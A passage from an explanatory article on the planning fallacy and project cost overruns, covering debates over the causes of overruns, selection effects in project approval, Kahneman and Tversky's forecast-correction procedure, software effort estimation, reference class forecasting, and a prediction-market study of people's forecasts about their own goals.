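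**Scope changes.** Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes in project scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that these changes raise costs but denied that they are the root cause. They argued that planners know projects tend to grow but repeatedly underestimate by how much.

This reply works if the growth was predictable, since a planner who has seen most railways acquire extra stations should allow for some. It is weaker if a later government decides to buy something better, such as a longer line, because the forecast may have been accurate for the original project. A single overrun percentage combines both kinds of growth, so settling the dispute requires records that separate the cost of the approved design from the cost of later additions.

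**Evidence of cause.** The critics wrote that "no evidence at all" supported the claims of delusion and deception. In reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed to the planners who had admitted to understating costs. These admissions refute the critics' claim about deception, although they don't show how common deception is. For delusion, Flyvbjerg and colleagues relied on Kahneman and Tversky's general research on judgment and on the fact that the errors lean in one direction. They gave no comparable evidence of how planners on these projects had reasoned.

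The reply also rejected the charge of a false dichotomy, quoting the 2009 paper's statement that delusion and deception are "complementary rather than alternative explanations". That describes the later work accurately, but the 2002 study was subtitled "Error or Lie?" and concluded that the explanation was lying.

### Ika's World Bank projects

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that planners typically underestimate a project's difficulties but also their own ability to solve them, so that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg tested the idea on his 2,062 projects and concluded that it held for about a fifth of them. He argued that the planning fallacy better explained the rest.

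The project management researcher Lavagnon Ika got the opposite result. He asked World Bank supervisors to recall a finished or nearly finished project and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. According to Flyvbjerg's response, Ika found the planning fallacy in only 3% of 161 projects and the Hiding Hand about four times as often.

Flyvbjerg made two main objections. First, Ika's data were memories and impressions, which tend to make a project look better than it was, especially when the rater had helped run it. Second, Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would favor success. The first objection is stronger. Random answers would still produce a 43% failure rate, so the uneven scale probably can't by itself explain one as low as 3%.

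Recorded costs are better evidence of overruns than recollections, but Flyvbjerg's 80% figure has weaknesses too. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have data on both costs and benefits, so it is unknown whether benefits made up for costs in the rest. "Planning fallacy" in this figure also means a disappointing outcome, whereas Buehler and colleagues' definition requires that planners knew most similar projects had run late. Neither Ika's ratings nor Flyvbjerg's data include what the planners knew.

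### Selection without biased forecasts

Flyvbjerg's argument from the direction of the errors assumes that honest mistakes would cancel out. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this need not be true of the projects that governments build. Suppose forecast payoffs are right on average across all proposals. If officials are more likely to approve proposals with higher forecast payoffs, the forecasts for approved projects will be too high on average. This is the same effect as the winner's curse in competitive bidding, and stricter selection makes it larger.

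The two researchers ran simulations to see how large the effect could be. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, also describes them. The researchers took 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010 to 2021 transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors to create forecasts, then selected the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of about 30%, the selected projects overran by roughly 15% on average. At 50%, the average overrun was about 30%. When they enlarged the pool tenfold and selected only one proposal in ten, errors of 40% produced an average overrun of almost 40%.

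These results are in the same range as the overruns in real transport projects, which averaged between 0% and 50% in 21 earlier studies. The results show that selection could produce much of the pattern, but they don't establish that it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors because they had no data on what rejected projects would have cost. Selection also has a smaller effect when good proposals are much better than the rest, or when estimated costs and benefits have little influence on which projects go ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

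Flyvbjerg and Bester later conceded that selection could create a bias in the records even if the estimates were "honest and balanced", and that it probably affects any database that leaves out rejected projects. They did not estimate how much of the average overrun selection accounts for, and still named optimism as the root cause.

One older study suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. The RAND Corporation examined 44 chemical plants built by companies such as 3M, Du Pont and Texaco, and found that they cost more than twice their initial estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that managers kept underestimating the cost of completion at every later stage. Selection at approval can explain why the first estimate was too low, but a new, unbiased estimate for a plant already under way should be right on average. Either anchoring on the original plan or continued pressure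 to make the plant look affordable would explain the repeated underestimates.

The cause of overruns matters less for setting a budget than for testing a theory. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that adding the usual overrun to every estimate would help a government predict its total spending more accurately, even if selection had caused the whole overrun. But adding the same percentage to every proposal doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't help officials choose which projects to build.

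## When case-specific information improves a forecast

Forecasters need information about individual cases to predict which ones will turn out better than the rest. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper includes a procedure for combining this information with the record of similar cases. The weight given to the case-specific information depends on how well judgments based on it predict outcomes.

### The 1979 correction procedure

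The procedure addresses people's tendency to match a prediction to an impression, which is a different error from the planning fallacy. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of comparable novels will probably predict sales in the top 5%, although sales depend on much that the editor can't learn from the manuscript. The best prediction lies between the class average and the figure that matches the impression, and it should be closer to the average when the outcome is less predictable.

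The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or easy to estimate.
2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Estimate the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, from past records if there are any. Without records, the forecaster can guess how often they would correctly pick the higher of two outcomes. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for the correlation.
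5. Multiply the distance between the intuitive estimate and the class average by the correlation, and add the result to the average.

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The expert would pick the better-selling manuscript in 80% of pairs, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

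This formula makes extreme predictions more moderate, but it doesn't fully correct forecasts that are too optimistic on average. Suppose past students forecast 34 days on average and took 55, figures close to those in the 1994 thesis study. A new student forecasts 44 days. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 55 + 0.8 × (44 − 55), or about 46 days. It predicts that she will finish faster than average because 44 is less than 55. But her forecast is ten days longer than the average forecast, so she will probably be slower than average.

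The remedy is to compare her forecast with past forecasts instead of past outcomes:

corrected forecast = average outcome + slope × (new forecast − average past forecast)

The slope is the average number of extra days past students took for each extra day they forecast. If it is 0.8, the corrected forecast is 55 + 0.8 × (44 − 34) = 63 days, which is 19 days later than her own forecast and 8 days later than the class average.

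The slope of 0.8 is assumed here, but in practice it should be estimated from records. A slope of 0 would mean that students' forecasts don't help predict who will finish first, so everyone's forecast should be the class average of 55 days. A slope of 1 would add the usual 21-day delay to every forecast, making hers 65 days. The slope equals the correlation only if forecasts and outcomes have the same spread.

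Kahneman and Tversky also gave a formula for how much case-specific information reduces uncertainty. If the information and the outcome are linearly related and normally distributed, the likely range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is their correlation. A student's own forecast would narrow the range by 36% at the theses' correlation of 0.77, but by only 7% at the 0.36 that Buehler and colleagues found for school projects. These percentages are rough because completion times are skewed.

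Forecasters may also overrate what they know. Kahneman and Tversky warned that hindsight makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts forecasting corporate earnings gave too much weight to their private information on average, and more so when their forecasts were more favorable than the consensus.

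Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the procedure will almost never predict a best-seller, and that an expert might object to this. They replied that a forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases in advance only by wrongly labeling many others as exceptional.

### Experts and models in software projects

Software researchers have often compared experts' estimates of project effort with those from formal models, which calculate effort from features such as program size and complexity. Jørgensen's *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (2007) reviewed 16 such studies. The average expert was more accurate than the average model in ten and less accurate in six. Six of the 16 were field studies, which were evenly split and found no large differences. His earlier review, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), covered 15 studies, of which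 five found experts more accurate, five found models more accurate and five found no difference.

Statistical predictions have a better record in other fields than in software. Jørgensen cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in 1954 that statistical predictions usually outperformed clinicians' judgments. Software projects may be harder to model because tools and methods change often and companies have few past projects to learn from.

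In these comparisons, both expert judgment and models can mix the inside and outside views. Jørgensen classes an estimate as expert judgment if the expert chooses the final number intuitively, even after consulting historical data and checklists. Many models need an expert's guess about the size or complexity of the program. In a 1991 experiment by Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula, five professionals each estimated ten finished projects, and their average errors ranged from 32% to 1,107%. The most accurate professional reasoned by analogy with earlier projects, which is closer to an outside view than to imagining how a plan will unfold.

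Jørgensen attributes the experts' success partly to information the models lacked. A manager may know, for example, that one of the developers has already solved a very similar problem. The experts' average error was 36% in studies where they had such extra information, compared with 157% in studies where they had only the information given to the models.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Only four studies gave the experts and the models the same information, and one of them was the experiment with the 1,107% error. Experts beat the models in three of those four, but in only seven of the twelve comparisons where they knew more than the models. Extra information may well have made the experts more accurate, but these counts don't show that it was why they beat the models.

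Comparing a project with past cases also seems to be more useful when those cases resemble it. Models that assumed the same relationship between size and effort in every organization were less accurate than the average expert in four studies and more accurate in one. Models built from the organization's own past projects, or from similar ones, were less accurate than the average expert in two studies and more accurate in four. The remaining results were mixed.

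Two studies suggested that the main advantage of models was avoiding very large overruns on projects where experts tended to be most optimistic. In the four studies that combined expert and model estimates, the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method.

Developers who feel committed to an expert's estimate may also work harder or leave out features to meet it, which would make the expert look like a better forecaster. Jørgensen found no study that measured this effect for the two methods.

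### Reference classes for projects, investments and films

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used real project data to compare reference class forecasting with two methods that forecast from the details of a case. Monte Carlo simulation simulates a plan many times, randomly varying its costs and durations. Earned value management predicts a project's final cost and date from its progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

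That result comes from a comparison that used data from only one construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles. The two rival methods were also not pure inside views. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a UK government publication, describes Monte Carlo simulation as a "semi outside view" because it uses historical data but also relies on the project manager's assumptions.

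Other comparisons suggest that the best method depends on the stage of the project and the accuracy of existing forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Bayram and Al-Jibouri in which reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early in a project, while linear regression and another statistical method did better once the design was finished. This may be because a finished design reveals more about what a particular building will cost. A researcher found no clear reason to adopt reference class forecasting for transport projects in Iceland, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

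Forecasters also have to decide which past cases count as similar. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off in 1979, using the example of forecasting a new novel's sales. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to show the full range of possible sales. Hardcover novels in general show the range better, but many have little in common with the new book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

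Relying on one or two familiar cases is risky. A large government organization once used the time spent on a successful software project as its forecast for a similar one. The earlier project had an exceptionally skilled team and unusually high productivity. The new project was more typical, and it ran so far over budget and schedule that the organization had to reduce the project's scope.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that using a whole reference class of past cases worked better for private-equity investment decisions than using a few cases the decision maker knew well. The result supports comparing against a broader set of cases, but because both approaches used past cases, it doesn't show how either would compare with a forecast built from a detailed plan.

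In a second study, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue using similarity-based forecasting. This method combines reference class forecasting with case-based decision making, in which people judge a new case by its similarity to earlier ones. It produced better forecasts than regression models. The details of a film helped the forecaster decide which past films were relevant, so case-specific information was part of the outside view.

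### Listing and estimating subtasks

People who list the components of a task usually forecast a longer time than people who think about the task as a whole, although Kahneman and Tversky blamed underestimates on planners' focus on components. One reason is that the list reminds people of work they would have overlooked. In one experiment, people predicted that formatting a document to match a printed version would take them about 8.5 minutes on average. Another group, whom the researchers reminded of details such as italics and special characters, predicted about 13 minutes.

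Estimating each subtask separately and adding up the results also tends to give a higher total than a single estimate for the whole job, because people usually underestimate small tasks less than large tasks, and often overestimate small ones.

A higher forecast is more accurate only if the original one was too low. In an experiment with six small office tasks, such as delivering letters and proofreading, one group predicted a total time for the first three tasks and separate times for the last three. The other group did the reverse. People generally overestimated how long these tasks would take, and separate predictions made the error worse. In a second experiment, people tended to underestimate the time needed, and separate predictions reduced the error.

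| Average error | One prediction for the whole | Separate predictions added up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2% and 5% too high | 9% and 10% too high |
| Second experiment | 13% and 26% too low | 0% and 8% too low |

Although people usually underestimate how much work a task will take, higher estimates aren't always more accurate. In a study of software development, estimating the parts of a task separately gave higher totals on average than estimating the whole task at once, but those totals were less accurate.

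Checklists are a simpler way to remind people of the parts of a job. Time predictions were 10% too low on average for projects that used checklists, compared with 38% for projects that did not. Some of this difference may be because better-run projects are more likely to use checklists. A checklist based on earlier projects can also add an outside view, because it includes work that previous planners forgot.

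When people plan exactly when, where and how they will carry out each step, they sometimes become more optimistic, rather than more cautious, about when they will finish. They may be imagining the steps following one another without interruption. A list of subtasks also leaves out whatever the planner failed to foresee, whereas the recorded duration of a finished project includes delays and work the planner forgot.

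### Prediction markets on people's own goals

The person carrying out a plan often knows things that no reference class contains, such as how much they have already done. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined how much this knowledge matters using Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability of a yes. The study compared 6,150 markets in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, with 6,272 markets that other users created about external events, such as elections.

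The final prices in markets on people's own futures averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the outcomes were yes. These prices were 4.4 percentage points too high on average, compared with 0.9 points for external events. When the outcome still looked uncertain, with a final price between 20% and 80%, the markets on people's own futures were 9.4 points too high. After adjusting for differences in market size, timing and price level, Chen and colleagues still found a gap of 2.2 points between the two kinds of market.

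Other traders produced much of this optimism. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, traders other than the creator lowered prices on external events by an average of 4.5 percentage points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices in markets about a person's own future by only 0.8 points, excluding markets on outcomes the person would not want. These prices were too high even when the person never traded.

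By contrast, the observers in the 1994 experiments knew the other students' deadlines and were too cautious. Manifold traders could look up a person's earlier markets, but they often knew little about the current goal beyond the question. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the traders shared the person's hopes or treated a stated goal as evidence that the person would achieve it.

In markets about people's own futures, those people's orders accounted for 38% of the total price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on external events. But 47% of the movement from people's own orders came in the final day. People's bets on themselves were on the winning side 4.0 percentage points more often than strangers' bets in the same market, but for bets made more than a day before the market closed, the advantage was 1.6 points and not statistically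 significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that people forecast their own success better than strangers do when they first make a plan.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple outside view, which gave every personal market the average success rate of earlier ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For markets created from 2025 onwards, the results were:

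| | Market price | Average success rate of earlier markets |
|---|---|---|
| One day after opening | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| At the close | 0.141 | 0.249 |

After one day, the biased prices were only slightly more accurate than the class average, and most of their final advantage came from information that arrived later. Correcting the final prices for their usual optimism improved the score by only 1.5%, too little to rule out chance. The prices' main weakness was that they separated successes from failures poorly, which no general adjustment can fix.

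The setting limits how far these results apply to ordinary planning. The traders used play money and belonged to an unusual online community, so people with more at stake might forecast differently. The person the forecast is about also controls the outcome and usually reports it. Someone who has bet on going to the gym three times this week can go once more to win the bet, or can place a bet just before reporting the result. The 38% therefore reflects both what people knew about their progress and their power to change or report the outcome. Other traders also helped set the prices, so the 4.4-point error doesn't measure how optimistic people were about themselves.
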